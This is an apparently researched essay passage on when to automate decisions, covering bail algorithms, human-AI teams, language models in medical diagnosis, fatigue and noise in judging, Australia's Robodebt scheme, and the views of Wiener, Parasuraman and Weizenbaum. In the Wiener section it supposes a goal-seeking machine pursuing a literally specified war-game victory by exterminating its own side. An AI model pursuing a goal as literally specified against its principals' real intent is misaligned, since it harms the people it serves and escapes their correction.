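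The algorithm is hard to compare with judges because court records show whether a released defendant came back, but nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done. If the algorithm favours releasing a man whom the judge jailed, the records cannot show who was right. The judge may also have seen something in court that is missing from the file, so jailed defendants may be riskier than released ones with the same record.

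Kleinberg and his colleagues got round part of this by using the differences between judges. A defendant's judge depends largely on who is sitting that day, so lenient and strict judges see much the same mix of people. If lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict ones release 80, the researchers start with the lenient judges' 90 and use the algorithm to pick the ten riskiest for jail. That leaves 80 released, as under the strict judges, and the researchers compare how many court dates each group actually missed. The algorithm was considerably better than the strict judges at choosing the additional people to detain.

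This method can only add detentions to those the lenient judges ordered. To estimate what would happen if the algorithm made every decision, the researchers first assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On that basis, the algorithm could cut failures to appear by up to about 25 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number jailed by up to about 42 per cent with no more failures to appear. The gains were smaller when the researchers assumed that jailed defendants were worse risks than their files suggested, but some remained even under fairly pessimistic assumptions.

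Much of the gain came from the extremes. Judges released nearly half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear. The same judges jailed other defendants with far lower predicted risk.

These are simulations, and no city has tested the algorithm by letting it decide in place of judges. But even a third of the estimated gain would keep thousands of people out of jail.

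### What else a judge may be aiming at

One objection is that judges may not be trying to minimise missed court dates. A judge might care more about preventing violence, or about not jailing black and Hispanic defendants at a higher rate than white ones. If so, she may have accepted more missed dates to achieve something she values more, and the algorithm does better only because the researchers chose missed dates as the measure.

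Kleinberg and colleagues had several replies to this objection. New York law told judges to consider only the risk of flight, so the researchers had not picked that criterion for convenience. When the algorithm ranked defendants by the risk of failing to appear, arrests for new offences also fell, including arrests for violent crimes. Most of the gain remained when the researchers constrained the algorithm so that it did not raise the share of black and Hispanic defendants in jail.

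These replies rule out the suspicion that judges were accepting some missed court dates in order to prevent violence, but they can't cover aims that nobody recorded. A judge who releases a risky defendant because he looks after three small children hasn't made a prediction error, and no count of missed dates can show that she was wrong to release him. More data on defendants wouldn't settle whether the law should let her do so.

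### The broken leg

Meehl himself described a case in which an expert should overrule the formula. Suppose an equation gives a probability of 0.9 that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. A sensible person would disregard the equation. Its designer could still reasonably leave out broken legs, because they are too rare to justify a weight.

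The broken-leg example works because the fact is easy to verify and practically settles the matter. Few facts that experts notice are like that. A hospital stay during which a loan applicant missed three payments comes fairly close, if the bank can confirm the dates. A loan officer's feeling that an applicant is "not serious about money" is neither easy to verify nor decisive. Meehl thought that clinicians should depart from the formula very rarely, because they tend to see far too many cases as exceptions like the broken leg.

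Some arithmetic explains why he was so strict. Take a yes-or-no prediction in which both kinds of error count equally. If a person overrules the machine in a fraction q of cases, and the machine was wrong in a fraction e of those, accuracy changes by

q × e − q × (1 − e) = q(2e − 1)

so overruling helps only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases that the person picks. With a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time, she has to find cases in which it errs at least five times as often as usual. If she picks a tenth of the cases at random, accuracy falls from 90 to 82 per cent. If she waits for real broken legs, and overrules the machine in one case in a hundred and is right 95 per cent of the time, accuracy rises to 90.9 per cent. She can lose a great deal more than she can gain.

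Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in this position, who see an algorithm's bail recommendation and may depart from it. A judge may do so because she wants to release more people in general, which is a matter of policy, or because she thinks the algorithm has misjudged this defendant. They therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that leniency did not count as a mistake.

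They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of them chose no better than at random. The other 10 per cent beat it in both accuracy and fairness. There is suggestive evidence that they did so because they were more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to highly salient events. So broken-leg cases do come before courts, and some judges can recognise them. A court that removes everyone's discretion gains accuracy from nine judges in ten and loses a little from the tenth. It would do better still by leaving discretion to the judges who beat the algorithm, if it could identify them.

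### Adding a person to a better machine

A human and a machine together can be less accurate than the machine alone, although people often assume the combination must be better. Accuracy can therefore be a reason to remove the person. In Leli and Filskov's (1984) study of diagnosing brain damage, a statistical rule classified 83 per cent of new cases correctly and experienced clinicians 58 per cent. Clinicians who also received the rule's answer reached 75 per cent, so they would have made more correct diagnoses by copying it.

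Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for the general pattern in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They selected 74 papers, out of more than 5,000, that reported how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The selected papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, contained 106 experiments and yielded 370 comparisons. The researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g) to put accuracy, error and quality on one scale. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

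The combinations beat people working alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone in the experiment, the people or the AI. Which of the two was better mattered most. Adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 when the people were better alone, while adding people produced a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better alone.

In one experiment, an AI was right 73 per cent of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55 per cent for people alone and 69 per cent for people with the AI's advice. When the task was identifying birds from photographs, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people know when to trust themselves if they are good at a task, but not if they are bad at it. That fits the results, since overruling the AI helps only when people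 can tell which of its answers are wrong, as the bird-watchers could and the readers of hotel reviews could not.

Explaining the AI's answers, or displaying its confidence in them, made no significant difference on average. This weakens the case for using better explanations to improve human supervision, as many designers hope to do.

This is the strongest argument for removing the person from the decision. If the machine is better, and the measured outcome is all that matters, the person makes things worse on average. But in more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the machine's advice, so we can learn little from the experiments about other ways of dividing the work. Only three experiments assigned the person and the machine separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was far too uncertain to rely on. Results also varied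 enormously between experiments. And in tasks like the hotel reviews, people looked at the same text as the machine, so they had no information that the machine lacked.

The type of task also seemed to matter. Losses were concentrated in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. In tasks such as writing or making images, the combination did slightly better, although that gain on its own could have been due to chance.

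### Doctors and language models

The experiments in that meta-analysis ended before doctors had much opportunity to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The first well-known trial with doctors closely fitted the pattern. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians written cases to diagnose. Those who could consult the model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent for their reasoning, and those with only the usual references scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who had only the usual references.

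Two 2025 trials qualify this. In the first, Goh and colleagues tested 92 physicians on how to manage a patient's care, where there is often no single right answer. This time GPT-4 did help the doctors, and those who had it scored about 6.5 points higher than those who didn't. They scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, and the trial detected no difference between the two.

In the second, *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues changed how the clinician and the model worked together. Each made a diagnosis independently, and the model then wrote a comparison of where they agreed and disagreed. The 70 clinicians averaged 85 per cent when they saw the model's opinion first and 82 per cent when they gave their own first, against 75 per cent with ordinary references. The model alone scored 90 per cent. The difference between the combined scores and the model's was not statistically significant,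 but in a trial of this size a real gap of several points could easily go unnoticed.

The later trials therefore qualify the finding of Vaccaro and colleagues but don't overturn it. A better procedure can recover much of what doctors lose by ignoring good advice. None of the three trials shows that doctors working with the model do better than the model alone, which is the result that would best support keeping a human in the loop.

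The written cases make the machine look better than it would in practice, however, because somebody had already examined the patient, chosen the relevant findings and typed them up. Bean and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without that help by giving nearly 1,300 members of the British public medical scenarios and asking them to work out what might be wrong and where to seek care. Given the scenarios directly, the language models named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. People who used the same models named one in barely a third of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever method they liked. Many left out important details or failed to pick out the right suggestion from the model's reply.

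The patient has to take part in the consultation, so he could never have had the 95 per cent. That makes this different from cases where people make a good machine's results worse by interfering. A doctor's skill in drawing out the facts may matter a great deal here, even if her skill in combining them does not.

### Advice only where people tend to err

If people lose accuracy mainly by overruling good advice and following bad advice, giving them less advice may help. Jann Spiess of Stanford and Bryce McLaughlin of the University of Pennsylvania designed an algorithm around this idea, Forbes India reported in February 2026. It made recommendations selectively, in cases where a person was likely to be uncertain or mistaken, while a purely predictive algorithm recommends the answer most likely to be right in every case. In a simulated hiring experiment where participants made 25 decisions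 each, those with the selective algorithm decided more accurately than those with the predictive algorithm or no help.

This was a simulation with simple choices. The designer also needs to know beforehand where people go wrong, which requires a good record of human decisions and their results. The study does not establish whether the best team beat the algorithm working alone.

A larger trial in real clinics used a similar approach. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a tool that checked the clinician's notes during a visit and interrupted only when it detected a probable mistake. Korom and colleagues (2025) compared almost 40,000 visits with and without the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors where clinicians had it. Patients' reports of whether they felt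 better did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI had an interest in the result, and reviewers working from notes cannot see everything that happened in the room, but the trial is still stronger evidence than a score on written cases.

In both designs, the clinician decides the ordinary cases without advice and the machine checks her decisions. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the machine proposes answers and a tired person is supposed to catch its mistakes, at the risk of automation bias. Neither design would preserve the clinician's role if the machine were better in nearly every case, because it would have to interrupt her nearly every time and she would be back to approving its answers.

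### What the machine was asked for

All these contests had an agreed score, whether it was first-term grades, court appearances or the marks a panel of doctors gave to a diagnosis. Wiener worried about the choice of score, and he explained why with a horror story, "The Monkey's Paw" by W. W. Jacobs. An old soldier shows an English family a dried paw that grants its owner three wishes. The father wishes for £200. Soon a man arrives from the factory where the son works, to say that the son has died in an accident and that the company, without admitting responsibility, offers the parents £200. They wish for him back, but when something knocks at the door that night, they use the last wish to send it away.

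Wiener wrote that the danger of magic is that it "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He expected automation to follow instructions just as literally, particularly where the machines learn. A machine set to win a war game will pursue victory as its programmers defined it, even if that means exterminating its own side, unless they included survival in the definition. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so programmers lacked the experience to write that definition well.

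Greater accuracy does not protect against choosing the wrong goal. In "The Monkey's Paw", the paw delivers exactly the £200 wished for, and the son might have lived if it had been less reliable. Similarly, a bail algorithm that predicts missed court dates perfectly is ideal if the city has chosen the right thing to minimise, but if the city has chosen badly, the added accuracy only carries out the mistake more thoroughly.

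People usually discover that they have asked for the wrong thing while they are still getting it. Wiener described this as feedback that "goes through us", because we compare each intermediate result with what we expected and can turn back in time. A judge may do this when a mother in the dock tells her that going to jail would mean losing her job and her children. If nobody can inspect the process until it has reached the final goal, nobody can turn back, and Wiener thought that the possibilities for catastrophe were then much greater. He said that he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle he could use to take over when it headed for a tree.

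A city that uses a score only to decide whom to jail may also overlook better ways to get people to court, even if the score predicts perfectly. In New York, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) tested text-message reminders on people who had received a summons for a minor offence, and the reminders cut failures to appear by about a fifth. The effect might be different for the defendants in the bail study, who faced more serious charges.

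## Machines that do not tire, and errors repeated at volume

A clerk who has been assessing claims since breakfast may look less carefully at the last one than at the first. A machine treats both alike, which attracts people to automation apart from any gain in speed or accuracy. Even a slow and rather inaccurate machine may be worth having at four in the morning if it makes no more mistakes then than at noon. Machines don't get worse because a shift is long, but they do get worse in other ways, such as when a sensor wears out or a lending formula stays the same while the borrowers change.

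### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why the Royal Air Force's airborne radar operators were missing German submarines during long shifts, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of later research.

*Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* describes a task Mackworth devised that is about as dull as watching a radar screen. For two hours, the participant watches a black pointer move round a blank clock face in short, equal steps. Now and then the pointer jumps twice the usual distance, and the participant has to respond.

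Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the session, according to a history of the research from the National Academies Press. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Someone who caught 90 of every hundred double jumps at the start would catch only about 80 after thirty minutes.

Missed signals are an imperfect measure of failing attention. *Beyond detection rate* points out that a detection rate mixes attention with response bias, a person's general readiness to report a signal. A watcher who has seen hardly any double jumps may start to demand more certainty before responding, and will then miss more of them even if he sees as well as before. Researchers also have to count false alarms to separate attention from response bias.

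The decrement also depends on the task. In 1977 researchers for the FAA, the American aviation regulator, had 48 men watch a simulated air-traffic display with 4, 8 or 16 targets for two hours. Performance declined only in the group with 16 targets. Rest can also help. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the subject, mentions an early experiment in which responses slowed over a 40-to-50-minute watch but improved after an interruption.

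Mackworth's result is still a good reason to use a machine for watching, where a machine can recognise the signal. It also suggests that people will do poorly at watching the machine for rare failures, since that is much the same job as watching the clock in his experiment.

### Bias and noise

If a tired official decides the same kind of case differently at five o'clock than at nine, her fatigue adds to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors, Sibony and Sunstein, call noise. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* illustrates this with teams at a shooting arcade. A team is biased if its shots cluster tightly but away from the bull's-eye, and noisy if its shots scatter. Noise is a lack of precision, while bias is the average error that remains however precise the shooting.

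Kahneman gave the relation between them in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

He called the equation "completely trivial", and it takes only a line to prove. Each error equals b + d, where b is the average error and d is how far that particular error is from the average. Its square is b² + 2bd + d². The values of d average zero, so the middle term disappears when we average over all the decisions. That leaves b², the bias squared, plus the average of d², which is the noise squared.

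Suppose five officials assess the same compensation claim, whose correct value is $1,000. They award $860, $960, $1,060, $1,160 and $1,260. The average is $1,060, so their bias is $60. The squared differences from that average have a mean of 20,000, which makes the noise about $141. Adding the squared bias of 3,600 gives a mean squared error of 23,600. A machine that always awards $1,060 has the same bias but no noise, so its mean squared error is 3,600, or 85 per cent less. Even a machine that overpaid everyone by $150 would have a slightly lower mean squared error than the officials, at 22,500.

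This is a strong argument for uniformity, particularly if Kahneman was right to suspect that noise often causes more error than bias does. He was struck by how much insurance underwriters disagreed when they judged the same case, and by how little they knew about their disagreement.

But the machine in this example saves the agency no money. If the officials' awards follow the same pattern over a million claims, their overpayments and underpayments partly cancel, and they overspend by $60 million, the same amount as the machine. The more biased machine would overspend by $150 million, although its mean squared error is lower than the officials'.

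For claimants, on the other hand, cancellation is no comfort. The one who receives $860 is still $140 short, whatever the next person gets.

### Parole before and after lunch

The best-known evidence that fatigue affects serious decisions comes from Israeli parole hearings. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, collected 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges over 50 days. A judge heard about 23 cases a day, at roughly six minutes each, and breaks for a morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions. Prisoners got a favourable ruling about 65 per cent of the time at the start of a session. That share fell nearly to zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65 per cent after the break.

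Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions wear down judges, who then take the easier course of leaving the prisoner where he is. Favourable rulings did seem to need more work. They took an average of 7.4 minutes, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and the written verdicts were nearly twice as long. The pattern persisted when the researchers controlled for the seriousness of the crime, time served and previous imprisonment.

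This assumes that the cases at the end of a session were otherwise like those at the beginning. Danziger and colleagues thought they were, because the order depended mostly on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard challenged this in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (2011), after obtaining data from 12 more hearing days and interviewing lawyers and a panel judge. They argued that prisoners with a lawyer were more likely to be heard soon after a break. If such prisoners also have better prospects, the success rate will fall during each session even if the judge never tires.

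Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, proposed another explanation. With six minutes left before lunch, a sensible judge may start a short case but leave a long one until afterwards. Since favourable rulings take longer, the last cases before a meal will mostly be refusals. Collins, in *The “effect is too large” heuristic*, notes that Glöckner's simulation of this habit produced an effect similar in size to the original. But the explanation requires judges to foresee which cases will be long, and according to Danziger and colleagues, the judges knew nothing about a case until the prisoner appeared.

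The psychologist Daniel Lakens went further in Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* and argued that the effect is too large to have a psychological cause. That seems a fair reason to doubt the fall from 65 per cent to almost nothing, though it can't rule out a smaller fall.

*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) examined further rulings from the same Israeli setting and found "a similar, though weaker, pattern". The pattern remained when the presence of a lawyer was held constant, and the paper found little sign that judges were managing the length of their sessions. Two of the four authors had worked on the original study, and this is a discussion paper about the same courts, so an independent replication elsewhere would be more convincing. The paper also estimated that each extra percentage point in a prisoner's chance of parole cut his chance of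 returning to prison by 0.6 points. If so, many of the late refusals were mistakes even for a board that cared only about preventing crime.

Fatigue therefore probably does have a modest effect on judges. In *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* (2021), Kahneman and his co-authors claimed only that mood, fatigue and even the weather have "modest but detectable effects" on judicial decisions.

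The size of the effect matters because people use the study to argue for automating decisions. In *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, Chatziathanasiou (2022) objects that writers on artificial intelligence in law cite the hungry judges study to answer worries about biased software, although the effect is doubtful. If judges refused nearly everyone before lunch, almost any consistent formula would be fairer. A small drop can be dealt with more simply, for example with the compulsory breaks that Meier and colleagues suggest.

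### One error in a million cases

An agency that decides a million cases a year and gets 1 per cent of them wrong makes 10,000 wrong decisions a year, whether it uses a thousand officials or one computer program. If it got only 0.1 per cent wrong, it would still make 1,000.

The officials' 10,000 errors are less uniform than the program's and easier to correct. An official who misreads a rule affects only her own thousand cases, and the official at the next desk may err in the opposite direction. If all 10,000 people appeal to another official, who also errs in 1 per cent of cases but independently of the first, only about 100 will still have the wrong answer. Running the same program again on the same data would leave all 10,000 of its errors in place.

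Statisticians call errors correlated when they tend to occur together. Officials' errors are somewhat correlated because officials share manuals, training and prejudices, so more than 100 mistakes would probably survive a real appeal. But two runs of the same program have everything in common. Its errors are also likely to fall on one kind of person, such as people with two employers, who will get the same wrong answer each year.

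Delay in stopping a faulty program also does more harm when volume is high. A program that handles 20,000 cases a week and gets a tenth of them wrong will produce 52,000 wrong decisions if the agency takes six months to stop it.

Uniformity does help once someone has found the fault. An agency can correct a program once and search its records for everyone the faulty rule affected, which is much easier than retraining a thousand officials and reopening all their files. Much therefore depends on how quickly the agency finds the fault and whether it is willing to act.

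### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme repeated one bad calculation on a very large scale. The Department of Human Services, which paid social security benefits through Centrelink, used the scheme from 2015 to 2019 to recover money from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, published its findings in July 2023, and barnoldlaw (2023) reprinted the overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*.

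By law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight. The tax office had only the total that an employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. The department had compared the two sets of records for years, and it used discrepancies to choose for review the 20,000 or so files a year where overpayment seemed most likely. A compliance officer then read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't explain the discrepancy, required the employer to provide exact payment details. The department raised a debt only after these steps. Officers sometimes used average earnings, but only in limited circumstances and often because the recipient agreed that the average matched what they had actually earned.

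Robodebt turned averaging into the standard method. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The department took a person's annual income from tax records.
2. It divided that income equally among the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. Where the average was higher, it invited the person to prove that he had not under-reported.
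5. If he failed to do so, it demanded repayment.

Suppose a woman is out of work for the first half of the year and then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight. She claims benefits only while she is unemployed and reports everything truthfully. In this simplified version of the Australian rules, the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
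|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $0 | $2,000 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $500 | none |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | $500 | none |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | $50 | no claim made |
| Supposed overpayment | $450 | none |

She owes nothing, but the supposed debt is 13 × $450 = $5,850. The scheme could also add a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring the demand to $6,435.

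Averaging gives the correct total for her year but the wrong income for each fortnight. These errors don't cancel out across the population, because people tend to claim benefits in the fortnights when they earn less than usual, when the average is too high. The calculation was sound only for people with steady pay, who were less likely to need benefits. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the commission, recalled in Austaxpolicy that when he wrote about the method in 2017 he thought Centrelink "couldn't possibly have done that".

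In September 2016 the scheme went from a limited release of around 1,000 people to 20,000 notices a week. The department had previously reviewed that many files in a year. It expected recipients to deal with the notices online, with as little staff involvement as possible, because most of the savings depended on that.

The scheme also moved the burden of proof from the department to the recipient, who now had to provide evidence against a debt, for work done as much as five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had closed. The department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters, and many went to old addresses. Only about 40 per cent of recipients had made contact in trials in 2015, so the department had reason to expect that most people would end up with an averaged debt by default.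 Others logged in and confirmed that the annual figure was correct, as instructed in the letter, without being warned that the department would then average it. By late January 2017 the department had raised debts from averaged earnings against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online scheme.

Automation allowed the department to apply the rule to far more people than its officers could have investigated, and it removed the officers who used to ask whether a discrepancy was really a debt. Anyone who telephoned the woman's employer would have learned that she started work in the middle of the year. The computer itself arguably did nothing wrong, since it divided by 26 correctly and staff had used much the same method by hand in the 2015 trials. Government lawyers had also advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet the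 following year did not mention averaging.

Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, set aside some debts because an average cannot by itself prove what someone earned. The department corrected those cases one at a time but kept averaging everyone else's income. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, accepted that the scheme raised accurate debts on the available information, and ministers cited his report against their critics. Two months later a Senate committee recommended pausing the scheme, according to a timeline by Victoria Legal Aid, but the government continued it.

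Victoria Legal Aid then took the matter to the Federal Court. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero in the hope of ending the case without a ruling. It also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion. He advised in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. In November the government stopped raising debts on averages alone and settled a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, with a court declaration that this use of averaging was invalid.

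Because all these debts came from one calculation, the government could reverse them together. In 2020 it agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel debts of $1.751 billion. It had promised that the budget package introducing Robodebt would save $1.7 billion over five years. Some people who got refunds may really have been overpaid, but nobody knows how many, because the department had not collected the evidence needed to tell. A class action settlement in November 2020 added $112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million, subject to court approval.

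CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes the commission's view that automated systems can bring "improved consistency, accuracy and transparency" when done well, and the commission did not conclude that governments should stop automating. Robodebt was consistent, but not accurate or transparent. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended a clear way to have automated decisions reviewed, plain explanations of how they work, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also proposed a body with the power to audit such systems. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle.

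In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission finished investigating six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission and another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It classed both as serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four people. It did not refer either official for prosecution, because key admissions they made to its investigators are not admissible in a criminal court.

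## When speed and accuracy are good reasons to automate

A buyer needs to know more about a machine than its speed and precision. Robodebt applied its procedure quickly and exactly, but the government used it to demand money from many people who did not owe it. The system that pulls an F-16 out of a dive is also fast and exact, and it saves pilots. Wiener and several later writers proposed conditions for automating that a designer can check before the machine makes any decisions.

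### Wiener's conditions

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener granted that a well-designed machine is faster and more uniform than a person, but said the brain can work with vague ideas that a computer of his day would have had to reject as formless. He wanted to leave people what is theirs and give "unto the computer the things which are the computer's". He thought this avoided both gadget worship and the view that any mechanical aid to thought is degrading.

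Language models can turn a vague request into a passable poem, so machines can now do some of what Wiener left to people. But people still have to decide what to ask for, and Wiener expected automation to add to that work. A person can plan a little way ahead, start, and reconsider when a difficulty comes up, but the designer of a goal-seeking machine has to foresee every step. Wiener expected the penalties for poor foresight to grow enormously.

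This is why he wanted the feedback to keep passing "through us". An agency can do this by starting small, but it also has to be willing to act on what it learns. Robodebt's trials had shown that most recipients never made contact, and officials expanded the scheme anyway.

Wiener also discussed fail-safe devices, which were then in fashion as a protection against accidental nuclear war. It is much better for a failing pump to empty itself of water than to explode, and an engineer who knows about the danger can design it that way. He thought the technique was legitimate against dangers people already understand but nearly useless against those nobody has recognised. A benefits program can also be designed to fail safely, by referring a case to an officer whenever the tax record is missing. That would not have stopped Robodebt, because its designers did not treat averaging as a failure.

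### Translation and medical diagnosis

Wiener wanted a human critic for tasks whose criterion nobody can write down as rules. His main example was translation. The United States and the Soviet Union both badly wanted to know what the other was saying, and neither had enough good translators. A learning machine could help only if it had feedback on which translations were good. He suggested a partial test, in which one machine translates an English text into Danish, a separate machine translates it back, and a reader checks that the meaning has survived. Passing is necessary but not sufficient, because a machine that left every difficult word in English would do very well on the test even though its translation would be of little use to a Danish reader.

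He therefore proposed that an expert translator should train the machine by correcting its translations, as a schoolteacher corrects exercises. The machine could also offer several versions of a sentence for the expert to choose from. In time it might need only occasional correction, though the office would still employ a linguist whose judgement people could trust. He thought this was the best anyone could hope for from mechanical translation.

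Hand-written rules were not enough for good machine translation. In 1966 an American advisory committee, ALPAC, found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators. Progress came around 1990, when researchers at IBM began to train systems on the debates of the Canadian parliament, which people had already translated between English and French. Human translators still supplied the standard, but through millions of finished examples and seldom by teaching the systems directly.

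His forecast was much too pessimistic about quality. By 2016 Google was translating over 100 billion words a day, and linguists checked hardly any of them. That is fine for a menu or a letter from a cousin, because the reader mostly wants the gist and can ask again if something looks odd.

Wiener had a stronger case when he warned that even a small chance of error can matter a great deal if an important action depends on the translation. Elaine Khoong and colleagues (2019) used Google Translate to translate an American emergency department's discharge instructions. It got 92 per cent of sentences right in Spanish and 81 per cent in Chinese, but 8 per cent of the Chinese sentences could have caused significant harm. If such errors are independent, a six-sentence leaflet in Chinese has a 39 per cent chance of containing at least one. Newer systems are better, but even at a tenth of that error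 rate, nearly one leaflet in twenty would contain such an error. In 2024 the American health department required hospitals and insurers to have a qualified human translator review machine translations of critical text, which is close to what Wiener had proposed.

Wiener's position is harder to defend in medical diagnosis. He thought that machines might help pick out the facts a doctor uses but didn't need to complete the diagnosis, and that a "closed, permanent policy" of letting them do so would sooner or later cause many deaths. The trials in which GPT-4 outscored physicians on written cases count against his view as a general claim about accuracy.

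A program called IDx-DR is a better test, because it completes the decision. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised it to examine photographs of a diabetic patient's retina and decide, without a clinician's interpretation, whether the patient needs an eye specialist. In a trial of 900 patients, it identified 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease. Patients it clears are due for another test in a year, and the disease usually advances slowly enough for that test to detect any disease the first one missed. Patients it refers see a specialist, who can reject its conclusion. The policy is closed in Wiener's sense, but only for one narrow question with a known answer.

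"Permanent" was perhaps the more important half of his phrase, since he held that people must keep reconsidering any arrangement as conditions change. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a program that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, because it was raising spurious alarms. The program had not malfunctioned, but the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients so much that the patterns it relied on no longer fit them. The hospital could stop it because clinicians were still reading the alarms.

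### Four stages of automation

Wiener asked for an unprejudiced study of systems that combine people and machines, and engineering psychologists took it up. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided any task into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each of these four stages to a different degree.

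The scale for selecting an action has ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if a person approves, which puts the person in the loop. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the option before the computer acts, which puts the person on the loop. At level 10 the computer decides everything without human input.

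Parasuraman and colleagues tell the designer to pick a provisional level of automation for each stage and then check how it affects the people who remain. The designer asks whether it reduces their workload or adds to it, whether they still know what is going on, whether they will stop checking the machine, and whether they will lose the skill to do without it. Only after this step should the designer consider how reliable the machine is and how much harm a wrong action would do, then revise the levels and repeat the process. Considering the people first is sensible because they will have to deal with the machine's mistakes.

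Under this scheme, designers can usually automate the gathering and analysis of information to a high degree, provided the automation is reliable. When a wrong action would have serious consequences, they should leave the choice of action largely to people, unless people have no time to respond.

The Patriot shootings show a weakness in that advice. In line with the model, the crew who fired on the British Tornado kept the authority to choose the action, but once they accepted the software's label, they had almost nothing left to decide. Giving a person authority over a later stage does little good unless she can also question the earlier ones, which requires some information from outside the machine.

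### Weizenbaum's exclusions

These conditions all concern how well an arrangement would work, but the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should keep computers out of some work even if the machines do it perfectly. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a conversation program that Berry, in *The Limits of Computation*, ranks among the most influential programs ever written. He was alarmed by how readily people confided in it. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains that Weizenbaum called calculation "deciding" and reserved "choosing" for what comes from judgement.

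He opposed any system that replaces a human function involving respect, understanding and love between people with a computer. His main example was a proposed computer psychotherapist, and he also objected to computer judges. If an application is likely to have irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee, he argued, people should not pursue it without very careful thought unless it meets a pressing need that nothing else can readily meet.

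John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", replied in a review that computer psychotherapy would be moral if it cured people. There is now some evidence that it can help. In a 2025 trial with 210 adults, Michael Heinz and colleagues found that symptoms of depression fell by about half on average among depressed people who used a therapy chatbot called Therabot for four weeks, a much larger fall than among people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations, and a waiting list is a weak comparison, though a realistic one for people who would otherwise have no therapist.

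Weizenbaum would not have accepted this answer, because his case did not depend on results. He thought that a patient or a defendant has a claim to be understood by another person. That claim is easy to sympathise with, but honouring it in court may harm other people. A judge who listens sympathetically and then overrules a better formula may jail somebody who would have turned up. A court could meet much of the claim by having a judge hear the defendant and explain the result, while the formula estimates the risk. A review of the book, reposted by akito-fujita (2023), complains that Weizenbaum largely left readers to work out for themselves whether his propositions were true, and the complaint seems fair on this point.

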